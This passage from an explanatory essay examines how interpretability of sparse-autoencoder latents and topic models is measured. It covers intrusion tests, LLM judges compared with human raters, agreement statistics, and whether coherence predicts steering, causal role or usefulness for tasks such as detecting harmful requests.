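The simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids beat Claude by a small but statistically significant margin. It was right 36.3% of the time and passed 16 of these 17 latents. A cruder rule, based on nine broad chemical classes, was right 35.1% of the time.

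Matching accuracy alone doesn't prove that Claude relied on the same information, but other results suggest it did. Of the 25 latents in which at least half of the strongly activating residues were the same amino acid, 14 passed, compared with only one of 111 latents with more varied residues. In 150 trials, the most common marked amino acid happened to be the same in the intruder as in the genuine examples, so it couldn't be used to identify the intruder. Claude was right in only 15% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same latents.

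Some latents did depend on context. Separately, Claude described each latent, and the researchers checked the descriptions against protein data. Of the 17 descriptions, 16 made a testable claim about context, and the data supported 11 of these claims. One latent was active on the amino acid histidine in a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. It was active in nine of the 23 such sequences in the data, and on no other histidine in proteins containing the sequence. Another latent was active on 98% of tryptophans, wherever they occurred. Both passed the intrusion test, although the first is far more specific.

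The bias also complicates attempts to save money by choosing promising latents in advance. Jedryszek and Crook selected 17 latents that reappeared when the SAE was retrained from different random starting points. Of these, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. Selecting the 25 latents that each responded mostly to one amino acid worked better, finding 14 of the 17 that passed overall. But Claude is biased towards such latents, so this result may only reflect that bias.

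The study covers one protein model and one layer, with one judge for the main test. The researchers chose the range of rarely active latents after an earlier sample had shown no link between reappearing and passing, so those results may not hold elsewhere. No people took the test. A biologist might have used the context that Claude missed, or might, like Claude, have looked only at the marked amino acids.

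### Checks for an automated test

A score near chance can mean that a latent is incoherent or that the test doesn't work. In an early pilot for the Boltz-1 study, every latent scored near chance, so the researchers checked the test on 20 latents already known to respond to particular amino acids. A working test should have given these latents high scores, but Claude was right only 17% of the time.

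The problem was the limit on answer length. The program was designed to read a bare number and allowed Claude only 16 tokens, but Claude tended to start with its reasoning and run out of tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens, accuracy on the same latents rose to 97%. Changing the wording of the instructions mattered much less, with accuracy ranging from 85% to 97%.

A larger token limit also gives a model room to reason, but this was probably not the main cause of the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 usually gave just the number, so it scored 86% even with a limit of 16 tokens, compared with 96% at 512. Without controls that have known answers, a researcher could easily have concluded that Boltz-1 had no interpretable latents, or that Opus understood proteins much better than Sonnet.

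Controls need to be as demanding as the claim they support. The 20 latents show that Claude can recognise a repeated amino acid, but not that it can recognise a structural pattern. Six latents associated with structure or function averaged 48%, and the three of these that scored at least 50% also responded mostly to one amino acid.

Trials that nobody should be able to solve are equally important, because a high score on them would reveal an unintended clue. Jedryszek and Crook built such trials by combining examples from five different latents, and Claude's accuracy was 17%, close to chance. However, these trials kept their original marks, so they couldn't reveal a problem with how the researchers marked ordinary intruders.

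The marking could have revealed the intruder. Genuine examples were centred on an activating residue, so their middle residue was normally marked. If the researchers had marked random residues in the intruder, a rule that chose the example with an unmarked centre would have been right 80% of the time without reading the protein. They instead copied the positions of the marks from another genuine example. A rule that used only the positions was then right 20.4% of the time, which is almost exactly chance.

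A smaller clue remained because the copied marks could come from a different activation decile. In 898 trials, the intruder had the most unusual number of marks, and Claude was right in 48% of these trials and 32% of the rest. Paulo and Belrose marked random tokens in their intruders, so their test could contain a similar clue if activating tokens tend to occur at certain positions in their passages or are rarely punctuation.

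Researchers should therefore match intruders to the genuine examples on anything that could let a rater spot an intruder without recognizing the theme. For text, this includes the number and position of highlights and the passage's length, language and formatting. To test a claim that a latent responds to context, researchers should also match the highlighted words.

The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. Claude found the intruder 28% of the time when it came first and 40% when it came last. Claude may have favoured later examples regardless of content, or found the comparison easier after reading the others. Counting the positions it chose when it was wrong would help distinguish these explanations. Shuffling the examples prevents the effect from systematically favouring particular latents, but doesn't remove it from individual trials. Testing each set of examples with the intruder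 in every position is more thorough, but takes five times as many trials.

Researchers can compare the judge's accuracy with that of a simple rule, as well as with chance. For text features, the rule could choose the passage whose highlighted words differ most from those in the other passages. If the rule does as well as the judge, the score supports the claim that the latent responds to certain words, but gives no evidence that the judge used anything beyond those words. If the judge does much better, especially on trials with matched words, it must be using other information. The rule takes very little computation, and researchers can apply it to tests they have already completed.

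Finally, the latent should be inactive throughout the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook took each intruder from a protein that had supplied none of the latent's genuine examples, but 5.8% of the intruders still activated the latent somewhere. Trials with these intruders hardly affected the average, but they made up 22 of the 24 trials for one latent, so its score meant very little. Checking the latent's activation on every token or residue of a proposed intruder would prevent this.

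### Surface patterns and meanings

Even a well-designed test doesn't settle whether a latent that responds to closing brackets should count as meaningful. There is a good case that it should, because people can understand such a latent and predict when it will be active, and a model that writes code has to keep track of brackets. Jedryszek and Crook likewise call the identity of an amino acid a legitimate interpretable property.

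On the other hand, researchers usually study a network's features to find out what it has learned, and anyone can see a bracket in the text without looking inside the network. Jedryszek and Crook cite earlier work on ESM-2, a language model for proteins. In that work, SAEs produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids even after the researchers had shuffled the model's weights, which destroys most of what it learned in training. Such a feature can therefore be coherent without showing that the network has learned anything about proteins.

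Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, score the two kinds of pattern separately for crosscoders, which are like SAEs but learn one dictionary for several layers of a language model at once. GPT-4o-mini reads the tokens that activate a latent most strongly, with a few examples in context, and gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for a shared meaning, such as US states and cities, and one for a shared form, such as digits or word endings. A latent counts as semantic if it scores above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for form, and as surface if the scores are the other way round.

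The table compares standard crosscoders with a modified version that encourages latents to draw on more layers. Each crosscoder has 16,384 latents.

| Language model | Standard: semantic | Standard: surface | Modified: semantic | Modified: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
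| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

For Gemma 2, the modified crosscoder has eight times as many semantic latents as the standard one. But the total number of latents with either label rises by only 6%, from 7,029 to 7,472. A test that gave equal credit to both kinds of pattern could therefore miss most of the difference between the crosscoders.

The exact counts are less certain, because no human checked the labels and each result comes from a single training run. Demou and colleagues warn that inexpensive judges such as GPT-4o-mini don't always distinguish meaning from form, particularly when words share both a grammatical role and a meaning. "Boiling", "frying" and "baking", for example, are all cooking words and all end in "-ing". If a latent for such words scored high on both scales, it would get neither label, even though its pattern is easy to recognise. In five of the eight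 crosscoders, more than half of the latents have no label, and some of these may have scored high on both scales.

An intrusion test can separate form from meaning more directly if the intruder has the same form as the genuine passages. Suppose a latent seems to respond to years, and the highlighted words in the genuine passages are "1914" and "1987", in sentences about history. The intruder could have "1450" highlighted in a sentence giving a mountain's height in metres. If the judge reliably finds this intruder, the latent probably responds to years and not just to four-digit numbers. If the judge's accuracy falls to chance, although it easily finds intruders without numbers, the test supports only the claim that the latent responds to numbers.

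## What agreement with human raters shows

Researchers who replace people with a language model usually justify the substitution by citing the model's agreement with human raters. "Agreement" can refer to four different comparisons, and a high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for another.

| Who agrees with whom | Usual measure | What a high value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with the model that made the groups | Share of raters who find the intruder | People can tell the group from an outsider |
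| Raters with one another | Fleiss' kappa | The raters are responding to something they all see |
| An LLM judge with raters | Matching answers, or correlated scores | The judge can replace raters on similar material |
| An automatic metric, such as NPMI, with raters | Correlated scores | The metric ranks topics or models much as people do |

In the 2009 study, seven of eight raters picked "taxis" as the odd word in a political topic, although the model had assigned the word to that topic. An LLM judge that also picked "taxis" would agree with most of the raters but be just as wrong by the model's answer key.

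Human raters can also agree with one another but not with a language-model judge. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models as raters on 20 datasets. On the Loneliness dataset, agreement among people was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing one in three human answers with a language model's lowered agreement to 0.61 or less.

A metric, on the other hand, can agree closely with the average of raters who hardly agree with each other. Suppose any two raters' scores for a set of topics correlate at only 0.2. The average of $k$ raters then has a reliability of

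$$\frac{0.2k}{1 + 0.2(k-1)}$$

which is 0.87 for 26 raters, because averaging cancels most of their individual quirks. A metric could correlate with this average at up to 0.93, but with a single rater at no more than 0.45.

### Matching answers and matching scores

The simplest measure of agreement is the raw match, the share of questions to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of questions without reading them, they will match 82% of the time.

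Fleiss' kappa corrects for this in much the same way as the correction for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, averaged over the questions. $P_e$ is the share expected if raters answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. For the yes-or-no questions, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. In an intrusion test where raters choose each of five positions equally often, 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.69.

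A correlation compares scores for whole topics or latents instead of answers to single questions, and it is unaffected by a constant gap between two raters. A judge that scored every latent 0.2 lower than people did would correlate perfectly with them. It would rank the latents in the same order, but it could undercount those scoring above 0.5.

How often a judge's predictions match those of human raters and how well their scores correlate can differ a lot, even in the same study. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to train SAEs that discourages splitting one concept across several latents. It measured interpretability with explanation-based scoring, in which GPT-5-mini used a description of a latent to predict which of 15 passages activate it. To check this judge, three people wrote their own descriptions of 30 latents and then made the same 450 predictions. Their predictions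 matched the judge's 97.3% of the time on average, but their scores for the latents correlated with the judge's at only 0.74.

Chance matches probably don't explain the difference. Jin and colleagues don't report kappa, but they print a sample trial for a latent that responds to round shapes. Six of the trial's 15 passages contain "round" or "circular". If the judge and a person each said "yes" to 40% of passages, they would match 52% of the time by chance, and kappa would still be about 0.94.

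A more likely reason is that almost all the latents scored well. The invented results below illustrate this. Each score is the number of correct predictions out of 15. In the last row, the judge and the person get the same two predictions wrong.

| Number of latents | Judge's score | Person's score | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | 6 |
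| 9 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The judge and the person agree on 438 of the 450 predictions, or 97.3%. Their scores correlate at only 0.74 because the scores range from 13 to 15, so a single prediction can shift a score by half that range. If the last nine latents had scored 6 with both, agreement would still be 97.3%, but the correlation would be 0.99.

The real scores were also high, with GPT-5-mini's averages for the five kinds of SAE in the study ranging from 0.88 to 0.92. The match of 97.3% is good evidence that the judge predicts individual passages as people do. The correlation is the relevant figure for picking out the most interpretable latents, but it is uncertain. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.87. This uncertainty does little to weaken the study's conclusion that the new training method has no significant effect on average interpretability.

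### How noise limits a correlation

Noisy scores lower a correlation even when two raters really do agree. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the latents. If the errors in two sets of scores are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two reliabilities. Suppose a judge has no random error and a true correlation of 0.9 with people, whose scores have a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.8, or 0.80. Even a perfect judge would reach only 0.89.

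The reliability of human scores depends on the number of trials and on how much the latents differ. A score based on 15 trials has a standard error of about 0.12 if the true accuracy is 64%. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25, the reliability is about 0.80. If the standard deviation is only 0.10, the reliability falls to 0.39, and a judge whose true correlation with human accuracy is 0.9 will show a correlation of only 0.57. A good judge can therefore look poor when researchers test it only on latents of similar quality. Adding some clearly incoherent latents to the sample would raise the correlation even if the judge were no better.

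The correlation of 0.84 between Claude and people in the 2025 version of Paulo and Belrose's study is therefore compatible with a true correlation above 0.9. But this upward correction isn't always valid, because the formula assumes independent errors. When a person and a judge answer the same trials, an easy or hard intruder shifts both their scores in the same direction, which raises the measured correlation.

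The invented table is an extreme case because its scores vary no more than chance alone would produce if every latent had the same true score of 0.95. Expressed as fractions of 15, they have a standard deviation of about 0.06. The correlation of 0.74 could then come entirely from passages that misled both the judge and the person. This could have happened to some extent in the study by Jin and colleagues, since the judge and the people saw the same passages. Researchers can check by giving the judge new trials for the same latents. If the correlation drops sharply, much of it came from the original trials.

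### Replacing one rater in a group

Neither a match nor a correlation has a natural cut-off above which a judge is good enough. A person's answers don't match the majority perfectly either, so it makes sense to compare the judge with individual people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. It asks whether a language model can stand in for one rater in a group, and it needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 questions. It works as follows:

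1. Leave out one rater. For each question, compare that rater's answer and the model's answer with those of the remaining raters.
2. Calculate how often the model is at least as close to the remaining raters as the left-out rater is, and how often the reverse is true. Ties count towards both figures.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
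4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose two raters pick "apple" as the intruder. If the left-out rater picks "horse" and the model picks "apple", the model does better on that question. If the left-out rater and the model both pick "apple", they tie.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost more. In the paper's experiments, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3.

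Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, applied the test to two judges of neuron descriptions. Their method splits a neuron's weights into several directions, each associated with a small set of words, and a language model describes each direction. In the first task, a judge reads a passage that activates a neuron and picks which of five descriptions best explains why. One description belongs to that neuron and the rest come from other neurons. In the second task, a judge decides which of two descriptions of the same neuron better explains a passage.

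Three graduate students in language processing answered 50 questions for each task, and ε was 0.15. The table shows the average of each figure from step 2.

| Task | Judge | Students | Students the judge won against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one of five descriptions | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2 of 3 |
| Comparing two descriptions | 0.897 | 0.885 | 3 of 3 |

Both judges passed, but in the second task the judge's lead was only 0.012, too small to count as a real advantage with 50 questions. It won against all three students because of the allowance, so the result shows that it was not much worse than a student. Avrahamy and colleagues don't report how well the students agreed with one another, although Calderon and colleagues recommend this.

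That information matters because a judge can pass more easily when raters disagree. Omar and colleagues' version of the test takes three human answers to each question, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small allowance. In their simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, because there was little agreement to lose, but never when it was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The raters who tested French word vectors with extra answer options had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, which would barely have met this standard.

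A judge can also pass without distinguishing good items from bad ones. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, 89% of the human scores for the consistency of summaries were 5 out of 5. A program that always answered 5 would pass because of the ties, even though its correlation with the human scores would be about zero. They suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores. This problem is unlikely in an intrusion test, because shuffling spreads the correct answers over all the positions, but it could easily affect direct ratings of a topic model whose topics are mostly good.

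Some evidence suggests that passing reflects accuracy. Only one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, a collection of labelled photographs, had independently known answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all the datasets, models passed in only 35% of cases with the default prompt. Choosing each model's best prompting method raised this to 47%, but some of the increase may be luck, because testing a model with several prompts gives it several chances to pass.

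### The step from agreement to validity

High agreement shows that a judge can reproduce people's answers. To conclude that its scores are a valid measure of coherence, a researcher needs a longer argument:

1. People's answers on the test measure coherence.
2. The judge's answers agree with people's on a sample of topics or latents.
3. They agree because the judge and the people respond to the same thing, namely coherence.
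4. The topics or latents that the judge will score later are similar to those in the sample.
5. Therefore, the judge's later scores also measure coherence.

An agreement study directly tests only the claim about the sample.

People and a judge may both find intruders from surface cues, such as a highlighted word that differs from the others. Their agreement would then be high even if neither had understood the passages. If people's scores and the judge's scores each correlated at 0.9 with the scores of a simple rule that compares only the highlighted words, they would correlate with each other at 0.81 even if they had nothing else in common. This is close to the 0.84 that Paulo and Belrose found for Claude, but nobody has tested such a rule on their data.

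Adding a second judge doesn't solve the problem. Jin and colleagues scored their latents again with GPT-5, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the kind of SAE. The scores therefore don't depend much on which of the two models is the judge, but two models from the same company could easily share a shortcut. Measuring agreement on trials with matched highlighted words would be more informative. If people still find the intruder on those trials and the judge doesn't, the people and the judge were relying on different things.

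Paulo and Belrose answered the human trials themselves. Calderon and colleagues consider this acceptable if the researchers have experience with the task, and there is a good argument for it here, because the people who use SAE latents are mostly researchers. But Paulo and Belrose also designed the task that the judge performed, so they may share assumptions built into its instructions that other people don't. Their results support the claim that Claude can replace a specialist who knows the test well. Testing whether it can also replace an ordinary reader, or a specialist from another research group, would need new raters.

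Raters may lack the knowledge needed to judge some latents. The three raters in the study by Jin and colleagues had high-school-level English, which was probably enough for a latent that responds to round shapes, but perhaps not for one that responds to legal or medical terms. If a judge knows more than the raters, its better answers will count as disagreement. Agreement will also hide the problem if the judge misses the same technical meanings as the raters.

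*ProxAnn* shows how much agreement can vary with the material. Raters read documents and keywords from a topic, named the category they saw, and scored how well other documents fitted it. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.55 to 0.71 for the three models' Wikipedia topics but only 0.31 to 0.37 for topics from summaries of US bills. Agreement was 0.80 on clusters based on Wikipedia's own labels, so the task itself was clear enough. The raters may have struggled with legislation, or the topics from the bills may have been worse. Testing clusters based on known labels for the bills would help separate the two explanations.

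The best language models in that study were statistically indistinguishable from a human rater. Matching a human rater is a weaker standard for the bills than for Wikipedia, because a typical rater of the bills didn't agree very closely with the others.

The most direct solution is to recruit raters with the right training. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* notes that earlier studies mostly validated word intrusion on general texts such as news and Wikipedia, and it used philosophy students to judge topics from philosophy journals. When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating the expert's answers as the standard and testing whether the judge or a non-expert comes closer to them. For a topic about fungi, a language model and a group of crowdworkers could both be compared with one mycologist.

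A judge that agrees with people on one kind of item may not agree with them on another, even within the same dataset. Calderon and colleagues found that all the models they tested on images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. They recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many domains a model passes.

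Paulo and Belrose compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with human raters on latents from one very small language model. Their comparison is decent evidence of how well a model's judgments match people's for similar latents in similar models. It is weaker evidence for latents that depend on long context, because each passage had only 32 tokens, and weaker still for Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging amino acids in the Boltz-1 study. Agreement can fall in a new setting, as NPMI's agreement with people did when researchers moved from LDA to neural topic models.

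New validation studies can be small. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, about 100 questions were often enough for a suitable model to pass. A researcher could have people judge 100 trials from each new kind of feature and use the model to judge the rest.

### Human judgement as the standard

A strong reply to some of these doubts is that people set the standard for coherence, because Hoyle and colleagues define it as something human readers sense. If the aim is to find out what people can understand, people can't all be wrong about it, as they could be about the weight of a stone. A list that no reader can make sense of is incoherent by this definition, even if a computer finds a pattern in it.

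This reply is right about coherence, but it doesn't make every answer on an intrusion test correct. If raters find an intruder because the experimenter highlighted its words differently, they are judging the highlighting rather than coherence. A score from 15 trials is also still an estimate of what people can understand, with the same random error as before.

The definition also doesn't specify whose judgment should be the standard. A list such as the one with "basidia" and "hyphae" is coherent only to some readers, so a researcher has to decide who will use the topics or features and choose raters like them.

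Agreement with human raters also doesn't settle which task the raters should do. Most people can see what the list with "loch" among the business words is about, but they can't find its intruder. Whether the list counts as coherent depends on whether the standard is recognising a theme or noticing what doesn't fit. A judge that matches people on one task may not match them on the other.

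## Whether coherence predicts usefulness or causal role

A researcher understands a latent only if five things are true, and an intrusion test fully checks only the first. If raters find the intruder in every trial, and the genuine passages all mention units of measurement, the researcher could easily conclude that they understand the latent without having fully checked the other four.

| Claim | Does an intrusion test check it? | Hard case |
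|---|---|---|
| The examples shown share a pattern | Yes | – |
| The pattern holds across the feature's whole range | Partly | The latent responds strongly to units of measurement but weakly to French surnames |
| The feature covers most cases of the pattern | No | The latent is active on "tons" and "min" but almost never on "kg" |
| The network uses the feature | No | Switching the latent off leaves the network's output unchanged |
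| Knowing the feature helps someone do a task | No | An engineer wants to know why a model is rude to users, and units have nothing to do with it |

Intruder detection draws passages from every activation decile, but it only partly checks a feature's range because each trial compares only passages of similar activation strength.

The problem with "kg" can arise because an SAE is trained to keep few latents active. Suppose it has one latent for units in general and another for "kg" alone. When "kg" appears, the SAE can use just the second latent if that latent's direction also carries the general meaning. The first latent then seems to represent units but doesn't activate on "kg", one of the most common. Researchers call this feature absorption. An intrusion test is unlikely to reveal it, because the genuine passages all come from text where the general latent is active, and a random intruder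 will rarely contain "kg".

A feature can also affect a model's output without being coherent. For example, one latent makes a model write "she" and "her" but activates on text with no visible pattern.

The feature studies below all scored latents through written descriptions. These scores can rank latents much as intrusion scores do, but they also depend on how good the description is.

### Replacing latents with predictions

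If researchers know what a set of latents responds to, they should be able to predict when each one is active, and a network that runs on those predictions should work about as well as the original. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They first replaced a block of the layer's neurons with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the block's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, with 32 active on each token.

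A language model wrote a short description of each latent. Llama 3 8B then read the description and a passage, and estimated on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the latent should respond to the last token. Llama made 327 million estimates to cover 10,000 passages. Its raw estimates were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them to match the distribution of each latent's real activations.

With every latent replaced, Pythia predicted text about as well as it had after seeing only 10–15% of its training data. Setting the block's output to zero did similar damage. The descriptions were therefore hardly more useful than assuming that no latent is ever active. The transcoder itself caused some of the damage. Even with the transcoder's real activations, Pythia predicted text only as well as it had after 25% of its training.

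Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity, which is the share of inactive latents that Llama correctly predicts to be inactive. Before rescaling, it averaged about 80%. With so many latents, that means roughly 6,500 false positives per token, compared with 32 active latents. Even a specificity of 99% would give about 330 false positives. Specificity would have to reach 99.9% to reduce them to about the number of active latents.

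Most interpretability tests hide this problem because activating passages make up a far larger share of the test than of ordinary text. The researchers also gave each latent a detection score, based on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. A description that led Llama to classify all the activating passages and 80 of the non-activating ones correctly would score 90%. On ordinary text, only about one in 200 of Llama's "active" predictions would be right. Intrusion tests are similarly easy to pass, since a random intruder seldom closely resembles the activating examples.

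The experiment can't show how much of the problem comes from the latents. Some latents may fail to activate on many cases of their pattern, but a one-sentence description may also be too vague, and Llama 3 8B may apply good descriptions badly. A stronger model with longer descriptions might do much better.

### Coherent latents in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text. If interpretability scores measured what a network has learned, they should be much lower for such a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

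- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a model randomised in the same way, except for the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, which tests whether a description picks out the right highlighted tokens. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, and only the control was close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in small models, and earlier research on one-layer models also found a clear difference between trained and random networks.

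This is probably because random weights scramble a token's vector in a consistent way. "Kg" still produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it. The control removes this consistency. A latent for "kg" in a random network is coherent, so a high score for it is correct, but the score is not evidence that training produced the feature.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. Entropy is zero for a latent active only on "kg" and 2 bits for one whose activation is divided equally among "kg", "tons", "g" and "min". In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise. However, high entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction,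 because the control also had high entropy. The researchers claim only that average interpretability scores can miss the difference between trained and random networks, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

An intrusion test could easily have the same weakness, since the highlighted words alone can reveal the intruder. Researchers could check for this by running the test on a randomised copy of the network. If the randomised network's latents scored 60% and the trained network's scored 64%, the 64% would be poor evidence of learning. Choosing an intruder whose highlighted word matches the others should widen the gap, because a latent that responds to one word in every context would lose its advantage.

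Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where it began. Other versions froze either the directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values. They compared these with fully trained SAEs, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The partly random SAEs reached 0.87 on an explanation-based score, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts by changing latents, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

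These figures seem to come from the version with limited movement, which is a less severe test than it sounds. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn 37 degrees towards it, to a cosine of 0.6, so the latents could still learn a good deal. But interpretability scores also stayed high when the researchers froze parts of the SAE completely. The editing result suggests that adding a causal test doesn't necessarily separate a well-trained SAE from a partly random one.

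### The latents that are active most often

Researchers usually report an SAE's interpretability as the average score of a random sample of latents. A 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argues that this can mislead, because a latent active on half of all tokens counts no more than one active on a single token in a million. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

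$$\text{weighted average} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. Their own score was the rank correlation between a latent's real activation levels and those a language model predicted from a description.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of words, while a small group of unreadable latents does nearly all the reconstruction. Suppose 99,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 100,000, while the other 1,000 latents score zero and are each active on half of all tokens. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is about 0.002. A typical token would activate about 500 unreadable latents and one readable one.

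Frequent latents that are hard to read aren't necessarily defects. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, examined latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Most had a partner pointing in the opposite direction, and the two were never active together. Retraining the SAE from a different random start produced different frequent latents, but they covered the same set of directions. The network may therefore represent something real in those directions that single latents divide up badly. Changing the SAE to break up such latents could improve its score but make it represent the network less faithfully.

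The weighted average still better measures how much of the network's activity on ordinary text people can interpret, whatever the reason they can't interpret the rest. If an SAE always has the same number of latents active, an intrusion study can estimate this average by picking random tokens from ordinary text and testing one of the latents active on each. The result depends on the text, since a latent that is rare in news articles may be common in code.

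### Interpretability and steering

Steering means adding a latent's direction to a network's activations as it generates text, to push the output towards a concept. If steering with a cake latent works, the model should mention cake when asked about its favourite food. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

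The interpretability score came from a version of detection, with a language model as the judge. For steering, another judge gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent answer that didn't express the concept at all would get zero.

Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest (0.54) when only about 50 latents were active per token, and it disappeared in the least sparse SAEs. But each level of sparsity had only 15 SAEs, so the correlations at individual levels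 are very uncertain.

Both scores depend on the latent's description, which could explain some of the correlation. If the description is wrong, the first judge will make bad predictions and the second will look for the wrong concept in the output. Both scores could then be low even if the latent's coherence had nothing to do with its effect on the network.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best by amplifying each one and measuring how much the probability of the most likely next token changed. Choosing latents with large changes more than doubled the average steering score for all three models, although the best average was only 0.40 out of 2. The correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero.

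The results show that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best latents will steer. The researchers go further and conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or possibly harmful, among the most effective steering features. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the steering scores came from the chosen latents while the interpretability scores were averages for each SAE. The chosen latents could have been among the most interpretable in their SAEs. Scoring the same latents for both properties would test the conclusion directly.

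Successful steering also does not prove that the network normally uses a feature. A strong enough push along a direction may change the output even if the network normally makes little use of that direction. A more informative test would be to reduce a latent's activation on text where it is naturally active and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

### Finding harmful requests

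Smith and colleagues also tried latents on a practical task, recognising users' requests for help with something harmful. They compared latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations using labelled examples. To make the task harder, they tested both on new kinds of request, some disguised with tricks that hadn't appeared in training.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 on the new requests. The best single latent did much worse. Classifiers that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

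Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost this comparison. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if the latents matched those concepts perfectly. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let a person read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* did this to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. Marks accepts that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

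The objection is a good one for judging coherence. In the comparison with the linear probe, a program chose the latents, and nobody had to understand them. But readability did help at an earlier stage. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set in their data contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two sets by punctuation. They corrected this and similar flaws, which probably improved the linear probe too.

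Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods were about as good as SAEs at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. None of these studies compared high-coherence latents with low-coherence ones on the same task, so they don't show how much coherence itself contributes.

### Labelling topics and applying the labels

Topics are useful in practice if people can name them and use the names to sort documents. *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (Doogan and Buntine, 2021) studied this with tweets about Australian politics. Four experts tried to label 780 topics from LDA and MetaLDA, a newer model designed for short texts. The researchers compared the results with NPMI and several other automatic scores but didn't use an intrusion test.

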